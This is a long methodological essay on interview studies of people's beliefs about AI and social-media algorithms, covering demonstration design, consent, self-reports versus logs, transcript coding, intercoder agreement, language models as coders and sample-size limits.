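The interviewer should test the first three demonstrations at least ten times each in the week before the interviews. Failures described in an old article may have disappeared, and an update can change a model's behaviour partway through a study. Before each run, the participant predicts what will happen. Afterwards, the interviewer asks what the result suggests about one related task and one unrelated task, to find out how far the participant generalises.

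With four orders, each task comes first, second, third and last equally often, and follows each of the other tasks equally often. Assigning five people to each order gives a sample of 20.

| Order | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Letter | Missing fact | Own question | Known failure |
| 2 | Missing fact | Known failure | Letter | Own question |
| 3 | Known failure | Own question | Missing fact | Letter |
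| 4 | Own question | Letter | Known failure | Missing fact |

Groups of five are too small to measure the effect of task order precisely, but rotating the tasks at least prevents any one order from influencing every participant.

Researchers need to save every prompt and reply, along with the date, the exact model version, and whether memory and web search were on. Lin and colleagues report only that participants mostly used DeepSeek, so readers cannot tell which version produced the fortunes. *Confirmation bias* names a specific release, gpt-3.5-turbo-0301. Each session should also start from a fresh account or with memory off. Otherwise, the chatbot may draw on the previous participant's conversation.

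### Consent, distress and debriefing

The surprise that makes a demonstration informative can also hurt participants. P1 learned in front of a stranger that an app might have analysed camera images from the shower. One of the Facebook users saw a hidden post from a friend who had needed support. Describing every output in the consent form would spoil the surprise, but the form can still warn participants that a model will make guesses about them, that some may be wrong or unwelcome, and that they can stop at any time.

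Wouters and colleagues asked for consent in stages. People agreed to the photo, saw their estimated age and gender, and then had to agree again before the more personal attributes appeared. They could withdraw by covering their eyes or walking away. Once, a bystander ended another person's session by putting a hand in front of that person's face. The researchers realised that a bystander could also raise a hand and consent on someone else's behalf. In an interview, a friend or partner in the room could similarly pressure the participant to go on.

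Gender estimates need particular care. P18, who has a non-binary child, was furious that TikTok's model guessed people's gender at all. Three of the 21 participants in the West study were non-binary, and "boy_prob" could only place them between girl and boy. The researchers knew participants' genders from the screening survey, so they could have offered to hide that number or to run the model only on the interviewer's face. Biometric Mirror also sorted everyone into two genders. Its makers kept these labels to expose the harm such systems do. They expected objections but received none. They suspect that the people such systems harm most often stayed away because the display resembled a real surveillance system. The lack of complaints is therefore weak evidence that the display was harmless.

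A face is also personal data, and so is much of what people type into a chatbot. Researchers who need only the participant's reaction can save the scores and delete the image. For a chatbot, they can use a study account with training on conversations turned off, and ask participants to leave out names and exact birth dates. Leaving out birth dates is awkward for fortune-telling prompts, which often include the user's date, time and place of birth. Demonstrations can also use other people's data. FeedVis collected posts by participants' friends, who were not in the room to agree to it.

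Lin and colleagues say that their institutions neither require nor provide ethical review for non-medical studies like theirs, yet their participants asked a model about real careers and relationships. One participant, P17, was already leaning towards staying in her department, and after the reading she felt that staying might be the more reasonable choice. Before such a participant leaves, the interviewer should make clear that the prediction has no factual basis.

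A debriefing should correct any false beliefs the demonstration may have given people. Biometric Mirror ended with a screen that encouraged debate and explained how to delete the session's data, and a printed sheet gave contact details for the university's counselling service. But researchers were not always present, so they could not check whether everyone was all right. Anyone who left believing that a computer had measured their emotional stability needed to hear that its predictions were close to random. West and colleagues chose not to tell participants how they had obtained the models because they feared this would bias the answers, but that reason no longer applies once the interview is over.

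Participants may also want to know how to stop an app from using the camera. If the researchers plan to ask about behaviour weeks later, telling them could itself cause the change the study is meant to measure. But withholding the advice to protect the data would be hard to justify to someone who has just called the app creepy. The interviewer can give everyone the same printed instructions and report this with the results.

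## Finding out whether beliefs or behaviour changed

A participant who calls an app creepy in the interview may go home and use it as before. Suppose a woman sees TikTok's model estimate her age. If she now thinks the camera analyses her, and did not think so an hour earlier, her belief has changed. If she says she will switch off the app's camera access, she has stated an intention. If she writes three weeks later that she did so, she has reported a change in behaviour. The researchers have observed a change only if they see that the permission was on before and is off now.

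One of these outcomes can occur without the others. P20, who was angry about TikTok's model, expected to change his behaviour but later reported that he had not. P8 felt vindicated but had deleted TikTok before the interview, so the interview could not prompt that change. P16 said he had "kinda figured" that the apps did something like this, which could be checked only against his baseline answers.

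### What participants expected and what they reported

West and colleagues asked participants during the interview whether their behaviour would change. Six expected it to and fifteen did not. Seventeen of the 21 answered the later survey, and eight of them reported a change. Four of those eight had said in the interview that they would not change.

| | Reported a change | Answered, but reported no change so far | Did not answer | Total |
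|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected to change | 4 | 1 or 2 | 0 or 1 | 6 |
| Did not expect to change | 4 | 7 or 8 | 3 or 4 | 15 |
| Total | 8 | 9 | 4 | 21 |

The uncertain cells all depend on one person. Of the six who expected to change, four reported that they had and P20 reported that he had not, but the paper does not say what happened to the sixth. It also mentions a category for people who planned to change but does not say how many there were, so some of the nine in the middle column may still have been planning to change weeks later.

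The eight people who reported a change make up 47% of the 17 who answered and 38% of the 21 who took part. The 38% figure is correct only if none of the four who did not answer had changed. If all four had, the share would be 57%. People who had done something may have been more willing to reply, which would make 47% too high, but nobody knows whether they were.

Stated intentions predicted reported changes to some extent. At least four of the six people who expected to change later reported doing so, compared with four of the fifteen who did not expect to. But a study that ended with the interview would have missed half of the reported changes.

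Some of the classifications are debatable. The paper counts P19 among those who did not expect to change, yet quotes him in the interview saying, "I think it'll make me more cautious." It counts P10 among those who changed, but the quoted evidence is that P10 "will be posting less identifying information", which is an intention. When a cell contains four people, reclassifying one changes its count by a quarter.

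The paper's abstract says the team "observed" long-term changes in eight participants, but the team only received reports of them. The conclusion says eight people spent less time on the apps. That doesn't fit P10, who planned to keep scrolling through the timeline.

### How long "long-term" was

The interviews ran from 21 June to 25 July, and everyone got the survey two weeks after the final interview. The first participants therefore had nearly seven weeks in which to change their beliefs or behaviour, while the last had about two. The paper calls every change reported in the survey "long-term".

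Two weeks is too short to show that a habit has changed. Someone who avoided Instagram for ten days could truthfully report a change and be back on it by the end of the month. By seven weeks, short-lived changes are more likely to have ended, but a holiday, a new phone or a news story is also more likely to have altered someone's habits. The survey asked about any change since the interview, so a participant who had stopped using an app for a week and then started again could still say yes. "Changes reported two to seven weeks later" would describe the result more accurately. Listing each answer with the number of days since the interview would also show whether most of the reports came from people interviewed recently.

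### Demand characteristics

Participants may also report a change because they sense that the researchers hope for one. *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment* (Orne, 1962) uses the term "demand characteristics" for the cues that let participants guess a study's hypothesis. These include rumours about the study, the invitation, the setting and the procedure itself. Orne thought that participants want the study to succeed and try to be a "good subject", mostly without realising it.

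Orne found people very willing to cooperate in experiments. When he asked acquaintances to do him a favour and then to do five push-ups, they typically asked "Why?", while those who had agreed to take part in an experiment asked "Where?" Other participants spent hours adding up random digits, even when a card told them to tear up each sheet they finished. Orne describes these trials as highly informal, with three or four people in each group.

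He also describes a more careful experiment on sensory deprivation, in which participants spent four hours alone in a well-lit room with water and a sandwich. One group signed alarming release forms and had a red panic button. A control group of ten had no button and knew they were controls. The groups differed in the direction Orne had predicted on 13 of 14 measures, and six of the differences were statistically significant at a lenient 10% threshold. Neither group was deprived of light or sound, so any real difference must be due to the forms, the button and what people had been told.

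Participants in the West study received $30, spent about an hour with a researcher who showed them something unsettling, and then had to say whether they would change. Weeks later, the same team asked whether they had changed. Orne points out that when researchers give the same test before and after a treatment, participants realise that the researchers expect a change. Answering "no" might also have made the West participants seem careless about their privacy.

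However, fifteen participants did tell the interviewer no. Six promised a change during the interview and eight reported one in a survey afterwards. If a wish to please had determined the answers, there should have been more promises than reports. Orne believed that cues to what the researcher wants work best when they are not obvious, and that people who notice them may make a special effort to be honest. "Has your behaviour changed?" is a fairly obvious cue, so it could bias answers in either direction.

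Some reports were also specific enough to check. P13 wrote that she had immediately denied TikTok access to her camera and microphone and had told her adult children what she had learned. P4 reported reducing the apps' permissions. The researchers could have verified the permissions by asking for screenshots of the phones' settings. They had no such way to check P13's statement that she was more conscious about what she posted. Her account of the settings is more convincing than a ticked box, but it is still a self-report.

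Orne suggests asking participants at the end what they think the study was about, and encouraging them to guess if they say they don't know. Otherwise the researcher and the participant both have a reason not to raise the subject, because a participant who has worked out the hypothesis may have to be excluded. He also suggests describing the procedure to people who have not gone through it and asking them to answer as if they had. West and colleagues could have described the demonstration to a few people from the same email list and given them the follow-up survey. If half of them had reported imaginary changes, the 47% from the actual survey would be less convincing, though it could still be true.

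Something similar happened by accident in the study reported in *Structured AI Demonstrations and Student LLM Use in Engineering Mechanics* (2026), where students received a question about the effect of classroom demonstrations before any had taken place. The paper calls the answers uninterpretable, but they might have shown how much effect students report when there cannot have been any.

### Comparing self-reports with logs

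People can misdescribe their habits even when they have no wish to please. Anthropic (2025), which makes the chatbot Claude, used its own model to interview 1,250 professionals. Of these, 65% said AI mainly collaborated with them at work, and 35% said it mainly did tasks for them. The company's earlier analysis of conversation logs found that people collaborated with Claude in 47% of conversations and had it do tasks for them in 49%.

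Anthropic offers five possible explanations. The interviewees may have differed from the users in the logs. People may rework Claude's output after the chat ends, so a conversation that looks automated may be part of a joint effort. They may use other companies' models for other tasks. Their descriptions may not match what they do. Or they may experience their use as more collaborative than it looks in the conversations.

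The percentages are also shares of different things, people and conversations. If eight users have five collaborative conversations each and two users have thirty automated ones each, then 80% of the users are mainly collaborative but only 40% of the conversations are, even if everyone reports their use accurately. The collaborative share in the logs also changes over time, and by January 2026 Anthropic put it at just over half.

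Comparing what people say with their own logs is more informative. In *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, 2026), 52 US adults ranked the ways they used AI for personal questions, then uploaded their ChatGPT or Claude histories to a tool that used a language model to classify each message. Only 12 had correctly named their most frequent use. Asking AI to make a decision ranked third in the group's self-reports but first in the logs. Asking it to lay out the considerations behind a judgement ranked second in the self-reports but second to last in the logs.

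Participants may have understood the categories differently from how the classifier applied them, which could explain some of this mismatch. Two human annotators agreed with the classifier on 72% and 74% of a test sample. Of the 52 participants, 51 accepted the analysis as accurate, but people may be reluctant to dispute a researcher's chart of their own messages.

After seeing the results, 19 of the 52 said they intended to rely less on AI for judgements and decisions. Although the researchers had avoided mentioning possible harms, the tool contrasted "Tell me what to think or do" with "Help me work it out myself", and most people could probably guess which one sounds better. Cheng and colleagues did not measure what participants did next. A second upload three months later would have shown whether the 19 kept to their intentions.

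Researchers cannot answer every question about change from logs. Anthropic (2026) linked survey answers from about 9,700 people to samples of their sessions. People who delegated more to Claude were about as likely as others to say they learned more with AI. The company cautions that these are self-assessments and that skills can erode even while people report learning. Testing those skills would provide better evidence than collecting more logs.

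### Stronger designs, starting with the cheapest

The easiest improvement is to repeat the baseline questions after the demonstration and again in the follow-up. An interviewer might ask, "What happens when you open the camera in TikTok but don't record anything?" She can also ask about something the study doesn't otherwise cover, such as how the app detects copied music. If answers to that question change just as much, the demonstration probably didn't cause the changes.

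Scores can also rise without the lesson. In *Thinking Like a Scientist* (2025), people who used an interactive lesson improved from 0.69 to 0.81 on questions about diversity in AI. A basic control group improved two thirds as much, from 0.63 to 0.71, though that rise could be due to chance.

Surveying everyone after the same delay takes little more than a calendar reminder. West and colleagues could have sent each person the survey 14 days after their own interview and again after two months. *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths* (2025) retested people's misconceptions after ten days and after two months. By the second follow-up, 20% of the people who had a neutral conversation with an AI had dropped out, compared with 11% of those whose conversation addressed their misconceptions and 8% of those who read a textbook. The study checked that the dropouts had not started with stronger or weaker beliefs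 than the rest. West and colleagues lost 19% of their participants and could have used the interviews to make a similar check.

Checking settings or logs takes more work and more trust. At the start of the interview, participants could open the permission screens for five apps, so that TikTok does not stand out, and send screenshots of the same screens later. *Evaluating the Impact of Community Oversight for Managing Mobile Privacy and Security* (2023) reports logs in which 61 participants (87%) changed at least one app permission. The changes averaged 29 per person, and all denied access. But 78% of participants installed new apps, and only 16% removed any. A researcher who recorded only permissions would have concluded that participants were becoming more cautious, which app counts would not have shown.

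Whether people act may also depend on how easy it is. Almuhimedi, Schaub and colleagues (2015), in *Your Location has been Shared 5,398 Times!*, gave people an app for managing permissions and sent them messages about the data their apps collected. According to a university news release, Spice's *Study Shows People Act To Protect Privacy* (2015), people quickly limited further sharing once they saw the numbers. People may do more with a reminder and a tool at hand than they would after an interview alone. Logging also collects more data from participants, and someone who has just been upset by TikTok's camera may reasonably refuse it.

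A randomised comparison group is the most expensive option. In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) assigned 274 US adults either to a tutorial in which they played the part of a language model in training or to a video about the history of AI. Trust in AI fell in both groups, from 5.13 to 4.70 on a seven-point scale after the tutorial and from 4.91 to 4.54 after the video, and the difference between the two declines could be due to chance. Without the video group, the tutorial would have seemed to make people more sceptical.

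Fan and colleagues also measured participants' choices afterwards, when a chatbot tried to persuade them to donate to charity, hand over money for no stated reason or book a particular hotel. The odds that it succeeded were 42% lower in the tutorial group, which was only just statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The tutorial included examples of manipulation, so some participants may have guessed that they were supposed to resist. They also made their choices in the same session as the tutorial, so the result does not show how they would respond a month later.

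In a study like West's, the comparison group could see the models after the follow-up survey. But with ten people in each group, even if five in one group and one in the other reported a change, the difference would not be significant at the 5% level (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.14). The comparison could be made larger without more interviews. West and colleagues had 810 eligible volunteers whom they did not interview, and could have asked 200 of them whether they had changed how they used Instagram or TikTok that summer. This comparison would not be randomised, because the researchers picked the 21 participants deliberately. But if 40% of the uninterviewed volunteers had also reported a change, the demonstration would not be needed to explain the changes that eight participants reported.

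## Coding the transcripts and judging what people understood

West and colleagues recorded about 22 hours of interviews. They transcribed the recordings with software that ran on their own equipment, which kept the recordings away from outside companies, and people then checked every transcript. Researchers turn transcripts into findings by coding them, which means labelling passages so that they can compare what different people said. Some researchers fix the labels early and apply them to every transcript, while others keep changing them as they read.

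### One answer, coded twice

Suppose an interviewer asks Derek, an invented van driver, why chatbots make things up. He replies:

> "It's not allowed to say it doesn't know, is it? So it just puts whatever word normally comes next. They want it to sound sure of itself, or nobody would pay for it. My brother-in-law's the same. He'll give you directions to places he's never been."

A fixed codebook is a list of codes with rules for applying them. For this question it might contain three:

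- **Correct:** the model produces likely text, and nothing in that process guarantees that the text is true.
- **Partly correct:** only one of these two points.
- **Misconception:** a cause that conflicts with how chatbots work, such as a wrong entry in a database.

In reflexive thematic analysis there is no such list, and the researcher makes up codes while reading. The two methods might treat Derek's answer like this:

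| What Derek says | Fixed codebook | Reflexive coding |
|---|---|---|
| It isn't allowed to say it doesn't know | Misconception, since chatbots sometimes do say so | No room for not knowing |
| It puts whatever word normally comes next | Partly correct | Talking without knowing |
| The company wants it to sound sure, or nobody would pay | No code | Confidence sells |
| His brother-in-law does the same | No code | Bluffing is a familiar habit |

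The codebook needs a rule for answers that mix truth and error. If any correct point earns "partly correct", Derek gets that score. The researchers can then count him with the other "partly correct" participants, and repeat the question after a lesson to see whether his score goes up. But someone who said only "it guesses the next word" would get the same score, and the results would leave out Derek's views on the company and his brother-in-law.

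A reflexive researcher would compare her codes with other interviews. If another participant says the chatbot apologises like a waiter who wants a tip, and a third says her doctor never admits to being unsure either, the researcher could develop the theme "admitting ignorance is bad for business". Braun and Clarke, in *One size fits all?*, define a theme as a pattern of shared meaning with a central idea. "Reasons for mistakes" would not qualify because it is only a topic, and people may have said quite different things about it. The theme preserves what Derek thinks is going on between the company, the chatbot and himself, but it doesn't show how many participants understood why chatbots make things up, or whether Derek did. A colleague might develop a different theme from the same passages, and Braun and Clarke would not regard that as a mistake.

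### Whether coders need to agree

If researchers report that 12 of 21 participants held a misconception but a second coder would have counted seven, readers need to know. Researchers usually check for this by having two people code the same transcripts separately and measuring how often they agree. Low agreement often means that a definition is vague, so the check also helps to improve the codebook. Braun and Clarke recount that in the 2006 saturation study from West Africa, two researchers applied a codebook, discussed their differences, revised it and coded the data again. Their agreement then reached 0.82 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

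Braun and Clarke argue that agreement between coders shows at best that they have learned to code in the same way, often with broad codes that make agreement easy. They don't accept it as proof of good coding. Two people trained on Derek's codebook could agree perfectly on "partly correct" while both ignored his brother-in-law. Braun and Clarke consider measures of agreement meaningless in reflexive work, because the researcher interprets partly through her own perspective and would have little left to interpret with if she tried to remove it as bias.

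Some researchers judge quality by how deeply the researcher has engaged with the data, which is much harder for a reader to check than a number. Researchers can help by quoting enough of the transcripts for readers to consider other interpretations. Quotations are not enough to support a count such as "12 of 21", which implies that someone else applying the same definition would get about the same number. A researcher who reports a count should therefore show that a second coder did.

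### How 93% agreement can be a poor score

Two coders who give nearly every answer the same score will agree most of the time even if they hardly read the answers. A good measure of agreement therefore takes chance into account. Krippendorff's alpha, one of the most common, compares the disagreement that the researchers observed (*D*ₒ) with the disagreement they would expect if they paired the scores at random (*D*ₑ):

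α = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ

Suppose two coders judge whether each of 100 answers is on topic. Each marks five as off topic, but only two of the five are the same. They disagree about six answers, three marked only by the first coder and three only by the second, so *D*ₒ is 0.06. Since 95% of the scores are "on topic", two scores picked at random differ with probability 2 × 0.95 × 0.05, so *D*ₑ is 0.095. Alpha is 1 − 0.06/0.095, or about 0.37, although the coders agreed on 94% of the answers. If each had marked half the answers as off topic and they had still disagreed on only six, *D*ₑ would be 0.5 and alpha would be 0.88.

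*Can AI interview?* (Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues, 2026), which reports an experiment comparing human and AI interviewers, found a lower alpha for the scores on which coders agreed more often. Two coders scored 395 answers from 1 to 5 for relevance and for specificity, meaning how concrete and detailed they were. The coders gave the same relevance score 93% of the time, but alpha was only 0.37 because almost every answer scored 5. They gave the same specificity score just 53% of the time, yet alpha was 0.65 because these scores varied more and 94% of the pairs were within one point of each other. The team used a version of alpha that treats a difference of one point as less serious than a difference of four.

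Because so few answers were irrelevant, the coders had little opportunity to show that they could recognise one, so the low alpha for relevance does not mean they were careless. Guven and colleagues conclude only that answers were overwhelmingly on topic. They are also cautious about specificity, because its alpha of 0.65 is just below the conventional minimum of 0.667. A study of lay beliefs would have the same difficulty if 19 of 21 participants shared a misconception. The researchers should report the raw agreement, the coefficient and how many answers received each code. They could also test their coders on extra answers from pilot interviews, chosen to include more examples of the rare code.

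### A fixed codebook in a reflexive study

West and colleagues say that measures of agreement did not apply because they used reflexive thematic analysis. Three of them coded the first three interviews separately and settled their differences by discussion. By their sixth meeting they had a final codebook, and one researcher used it to code the other 18 transcripts.

Braun and Clarke would probably call West and colleagues' method "codebook" analysis, because reflexive analysis has no final codebook. In codebook analysis, researchers use a structured framework but still value their own interpretation. Braun and Clarke reserve "coding reliability" for approaches in which agreement between coders is a key measure of quality. Researchers using codebook analysis usually don't measure agreement, so West and colleagues could have used the codebook label without changing their procedure.

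Renaming the method would not satisfy researchers who want agreement between coders measured. Counts such as the 15 participants who thought apps analyse images to learn about users depend mostly on one person's coding. The codebook may also reflect the views of the first three people interviewed, whose transcripts it was based on. If the participant numbers follow the order of the interviews, all three were aged 26 to 35 and had a master's degree or a PhD. A 50-year-old might have said something that no code covered, and the paper does not say whether the single coder could add one.

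Defenders of the procedure could reply that Braun and Clarke themselves accept mixtures of methods when researchers justify them. West and colleagues' reason was that they wanted each of their team's areas of expertise (security, machine learning and human-computer interaction) to shape the codes. They also kept discussing the results after fixing the codebook. The procedure saved a lot of work, too, because it required 27 transcript codings instead of the 63 needed for all three researchers to code every transcript.

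But the stated reason supports involving several people, and 18 of the 21 transcripts had only one coder. If a second person had coded five of those 18, the paper could have reported agreement between the coders for its counts without changing its interpretations.

The findings also mix topics and themes. Headings such as "Privacy, Transparency, and Trust in Social Media Applications" name topics. The finding that TikTok's model felt creepy is closer to a theme in Braun and Clarke's sense, because it connects remarks about opening the camera by accident and about hackers watching people at home through the idea of being observed without having agreed to it.

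### Deciding what counts as correct

Derek's codebook assumes that the reason chatbots make things up is known. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) is a possible basis for an answer key. Lin, a psychologist, describes six beliefs found in science, the media and official policy, and argues that they mistake part of the truth for the whole.

| Belief | What supports it | What it leaves out |
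|---|---|---|
| It is just autocomplete | Developers first train the model to predict the next piece of text | Further training and tools such as web search change what the product can do |
| It gives you the average of the internet | The model learns which continuations are likely | Prompts and settings affect which one it produces |
| It just memorises its training text | It sometimes reproduces passages word for word | It also recombines what it has learned |
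| It remembers everything about me, or nothing | The numbers inside the model stay fixed during a chat | The product may store information separately |
| Safety training is a removable filter | Some products do have separate filters | The training changes the same numbers that hold the model's knowledge and skills |
| It thinks like a human, or understands nothing | It does many tasks well without a human-like mind | Skill at a task is not evidence of beliefs or desires, but it is still skill |

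A codebook based on this table could record separately what an answer gets right and what it leaves out. It would also correct a weakness in Derek's codebook and the poll Mishra discusses, which both give credit for next-word prediction without asking whether the person thinks that is all a chatbot does. Lin would call that belief a misconception. Even Derek's claim that the chatbot isn't allowed to say it doesn't know has some basis. Developers train models further on people's ratings of the models' replies, and if the raters prefer confident answers, the model may learn to guess.

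Many of Lin's examples are slogans used by people who write about AI, such as "stochastic parrots". Someone who thinks employees type the AI's replies holds none of the six beliefs, so a codebook for lay interviews also needs a code for other beliefs.

Researchers who study folk theories instead ask how people use their beliefs. Suppose Derek adds that he ignores the chatbot's tone and checks anything that involves money. His theory about the company has led him to a sensible habit, whether or not the theory is true, but a codebook of misconceptions would not record that.

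A researcher who looks only at how people use their beliefs may overlook a dangerous one. For example, someone who thinks a chatbot copies doses from a verified medical database may feel reassured and take the wrong dose. Researchers can code the same transcript for whether each belief is correct, which they need to know to plan a lesson, and for how people use it, which they need to know to explain behaviour.

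The answer key also needs dates for beliefs about what AI can do. "AI cannot prove new mathematics" was a fair answer in 2022. In late 2026 it is false, because AI systems have proved theorems that mathematicians had been unable to prove. Researchers comparing interviews from the two years have to score each answer by what was true when the participant gave it. For each statement, the key should include the verdict, the evidence and the date the researchers last checked it. They should check again after the final interview, since a verdict can change during a study. Interviewers also need to ask whether a participant who says "cannot" means that AI has not done something yet or that it never could.

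The key also has to specify the product. Lin quotes guidance from academic publishers, as of 1 April 2026, warning that some models have incomplete knowledge because their training data stop at a certain date. Lin objects that this depends on how the whole system gets its information. "It doesn't know today's news" can be true of a model but false of a chatbot that adds web search to the same model.

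### Language models as coders

Coding hundreds of answers is tedious, and some researchers now give part of the work to language models. In *Scaling Qualitative Analysis with Large Language Models*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 score interviews with maths teachers for evidence of understanding, a task much like scoring lay people's answers about AI. For each of four mathematical ideas, the model gave 0 for no evidence, 1 for partial and 2 for explicit evidence. Two experts had agreed on their own scores for the same 60 transcripts.

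With the first version of the instructions, the model matched 69% of the experts' scores (kappa 0.43). The researchers then refined the instructions on other transcripts, told the model to reason in steps and took the most common score from ten runs. These changes raised the match to 81% (kappa 0.61), but the model matched all four scores for only 45% of the teachers. On one idea, a simpler version of the procedure matched 93% of the scores but had a kappa of only 0.20, probably because most teachers had the same score, as in the relevance data of Guven and colleagues. Models newer than GPT-4.1 may do better.

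Agreement with human coders may also be the wrong test of a model's coding. In *Agreement Is Not Quality* (Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues, 2026), three trained people and five models applied 72 codes to messages that teachers had sent to an AI platform. The team measured agreement between two coders by dividing the number of codes both gave a message by the number either gave it. The average was 0.52 between two people and 0.30 between a person and a model, so the models did worse by the usual standard. An education expert then compared pairs of codings without knowing which coder had produced each. When the expert clearly preferred either a person's coding or a model's, the choice was the person's in 51.5% of cases and the model's in 48.5%, a difference that could easily be chance.

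The three people had discussed the codes in three rounds of practice, while the models received only written definitions. Some of the higher agreement between people may therefore come from training together, as Braun and Clarke would expect. But Liu and colleagues used a single expert, and another might have sided with the human coders. The expert preferred Claude Opus 4.8 to the human coders in 59% of clear-cut comparisons, but Claude Haiku 4.5 in only 37%. Models did badly on codes that depended on unstated intentions. For example, the expert endorsed the code for adapting teaching to different levels 86% of the time when only a person had applied it, compared with 27% when only a model had.

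Choosing which passages to code can be a problem in itself. *Comparing LLM-Based Conversational and Graphical Interfaces for Industrial Decision Tasks* (2026) found that people identified the relevant passages better than the models did. The study gave the models the human selections before measuring agreement, which makes the task easier than coding a whole transcript.

A model's errors may also affect some participants more than others. In *Using Large Language Models for Qualitative Analysis can Introduce Serious Bias*, Ashwin, Chhabra and Rao (2023) found that the errors early models made when coding interviews with Rohingya refugees varied with the characteristics of the person speaking. If a model more often misread answers from people with less schooling, a study could report a gap in understanding that came partly from the coding. Researchers can check for this by coding some answers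 from each group by hand and comparing the model's error rates between groups.

*Co-Creating Neurorehabilitation Technology Alongside Lived Experience Experts* (2026) describes a cautious way to use a model. The researchers removed identifying details from transcripts of five group discussions, then compared the model's work on two of them with a human analysis before using it on the other three. They could check its output against quotations. They did not ask it for themes, partly because Hill and colleagues had found that models were no worse than people at applying a codebook to healthcare discussions but less consistent when they had to interpret tone and context.

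### The case against AI in reflexive analysis

Many qualitative researchers reject any use of generative AI in reflexive work. In the open letter *We reject the use of generative artificial intelligence for reflexive qualitative research* (Jowsey, Braun and colleagues, 2025), 419 researchers from 32 countries argue that reflexive analysis requires a person who can reflect on how their own point of view shapes the interpretation. They also object on grounds of social and environmental justice. Glessmer (2026), in a blog post welcoming the letter, mentions its concern for the workers who have to filter out toxic content.

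Jowsey and others tested Microsoft's Copilot on five published data sets. De Paoli (2025), in *Can machines perform a qualitative data analysis?*, re-examines their results for one of these, a study of 33 parents and practitioners. Copilot produced themes only for the parents and fabricated seven of its eight quotations. De Paoli blames the design of the test, because the researchers gave Copilot the whole data set and all six phases of the analysis in one prompt and made little attempt to improve the result. De Paoli thinks the important question is whether a person and a model working together can produce an analysis close enough to a human analyst's.

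Better results would not answer the letter's main objection. If reflexive analysis by definition requires researchers to examine their own position, a model's analysis is not reflexive even when nobody can tell it from a person's. By the same reasoning, the objection gives little reason not to have a model apply Derek's three codes. De Paoli points out, however, that the letter also makes broader claims, including that generative AI is "incapable of meaning making". A coder using the last row of Lin's taxonomy might mark this belief about AI as a misconception. The signatories could reply that they dispute Lin's idea of understanding.

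The letter calls generative AI "inappropriate in all phases of reflexive qualitative analysis", according to *Qualitative researchers' AI rejection is based on identity, not reason*, a critical opinion piece by Goh (2026). Others would allow some use. Friese, Nguyen-Trung and colleagues (2026) accept AI under the researcher's close control, and Greenhalgh, in *Reflexive Qualitative Research and Generative AI*, distinguishes analysis led by AI from analysis led by people. Under either view, a researcher could probably develop the theme about admitting ignorance herself and then ask a model for passages that contradict it. She would still have to check that each passage is in the transcripts, since the model might have made it up.

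## What a small study can say about the public

Coding the interviews gives researchers a list of beliefs, often with a count beside each one. They then have to decide what they can say about people they did not interview. Derek, the invented van driver, thinks chatbots bluff because admitting ignorance would be bad for business. His interview is enough to show that somebody thinks this, but researchers would need different evidence to claim that most people do.

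| Claim | What it needs | What about 20 interviews offer |
|---|---|---|
| Some people believe chatbots copy stored replies | One person who clearly holds the belief and did not get it from the interviewer | Enough |
| These are the main kinds of belief about how chatbots answer | Participants who differ in ways that matter, and good probing | Often enough for common beliefs |
| Most people believe chatbots copy stored replies | A random sample, usually of several hundred | A hint, if nearly everyone agrees |
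| Graduates believe it less often than other people | A random sample with enough people in each group | A hypothesis |
| The demonstration made people more cautious | A comparison group, preferably assigned at random | Participants' own accounts of why they changed |

Showing that a belief exists can be useful in itself. In *How many cases do I need?*, the sociologist Small (2009) argues that a single well-studied case can justify saying that a practice or process exists. In the study by West and colleagues, for example, P7 ruled out that analysis happens before posting. A designer who reads this knows that at least one user misjudged where analysis happens, and can check whether a notice in the app would correct him. But P7's answer would show very little if the interviewer had suggested the idea and he had only agreed.

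Listing the main beliefs requires interviewing more people, though not necessarily many more. *Assessing what to address in science communication* (Bruine de Bruin and Bostrom, 2013) says that 10 to 15 interviews are often enough to capture the most common beliefs, and advises recruiting people from diverse backgrounds. Such a list can easily leave out rare beliefs.

Comparisons between groups are much harder to support. West and colleagues write that people who used social media for leisure interacted with the camera less than those who used it for social or professional reasons. But all 21 participants used social media for leisure, and only three used it for nothing else, so the comparison seems to be between three people and 18. Even if half of the 18 had used the camera a lot and none of the three had, the difference could easily be due to chance (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.23). A study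 needs about 42 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as 60% against 30%, and nearly 400 in each group for 50% against 40%.

### How uncertain the counts are

A confidence interval gives the range of population shares that fit reasonably well with what the researchers observed. For small samples, the Wilson interval is a good choice. If *p* is the observed share, *n* the number of people and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence, its two ends are:

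[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

| Result in the West study | Observed | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| Reported a change, among those who answered the follow-up | 8 of 17 (47%) | 26% to 69% |
| Reported a change, counting people who did not reply as unchanged | 8 of 21 (38%) | 21% to 59% |
| Thought apps analyse images to learn more about users | 15 of 21 (71%) | 50% to 86% |
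| Thought apps learn from likes, follows and similar activity | 21 of 21 (100%) | 85% to 100% |

The first two intervals each range from a clear minority to a clear majority, so the study does not show whether most users would report a change. The third result only just supports "most", while the last supports it easily, so even a small sample can sometimes be enough for a claim about a majority when everyone in it agrees.

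The ten-to-seven preference for TikTok's model over Instagram's is weaker still. If users in general were equally likely to prefer either model, a split at least this uneven would occur in about 63% of samples of 17 people (p ≈ 0.63). Only a split of 13 to 4 or wider would have passed the usual 5% threshold. West and colleagues suggest that more people preferred TikTok's model because it collected less data and its purpose was easier to understand. P4 did give the smaller amount of data as a reason, and that is still a finding about P4, but there may be no general preference to explain.

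Even these figures assume a random sample, and a hand-picked group of volunteers is not one. A confidence interval accounts for chance variation in sampling, but not for who was on the university's email list or who wanted to take part. The formula uses only the counts, so it would give the same interval for 8 of 21 computer science professors.

### Whether to report counts

Some qualitative researchers give a count for every finding, and others avoid numbers. The best argument for giving counts is that readers can check words such as "most" and "some". West and colleagues write that all participants wanted more transparency about the models, but report that twelve wanted as much information as possible, five wanted a limited amount, and three felt that they already knew about the data collection and did not need to be told. The counts let readers see that the last three are exceptions to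 "all", and that the total is 20 although the study had 21 participants.

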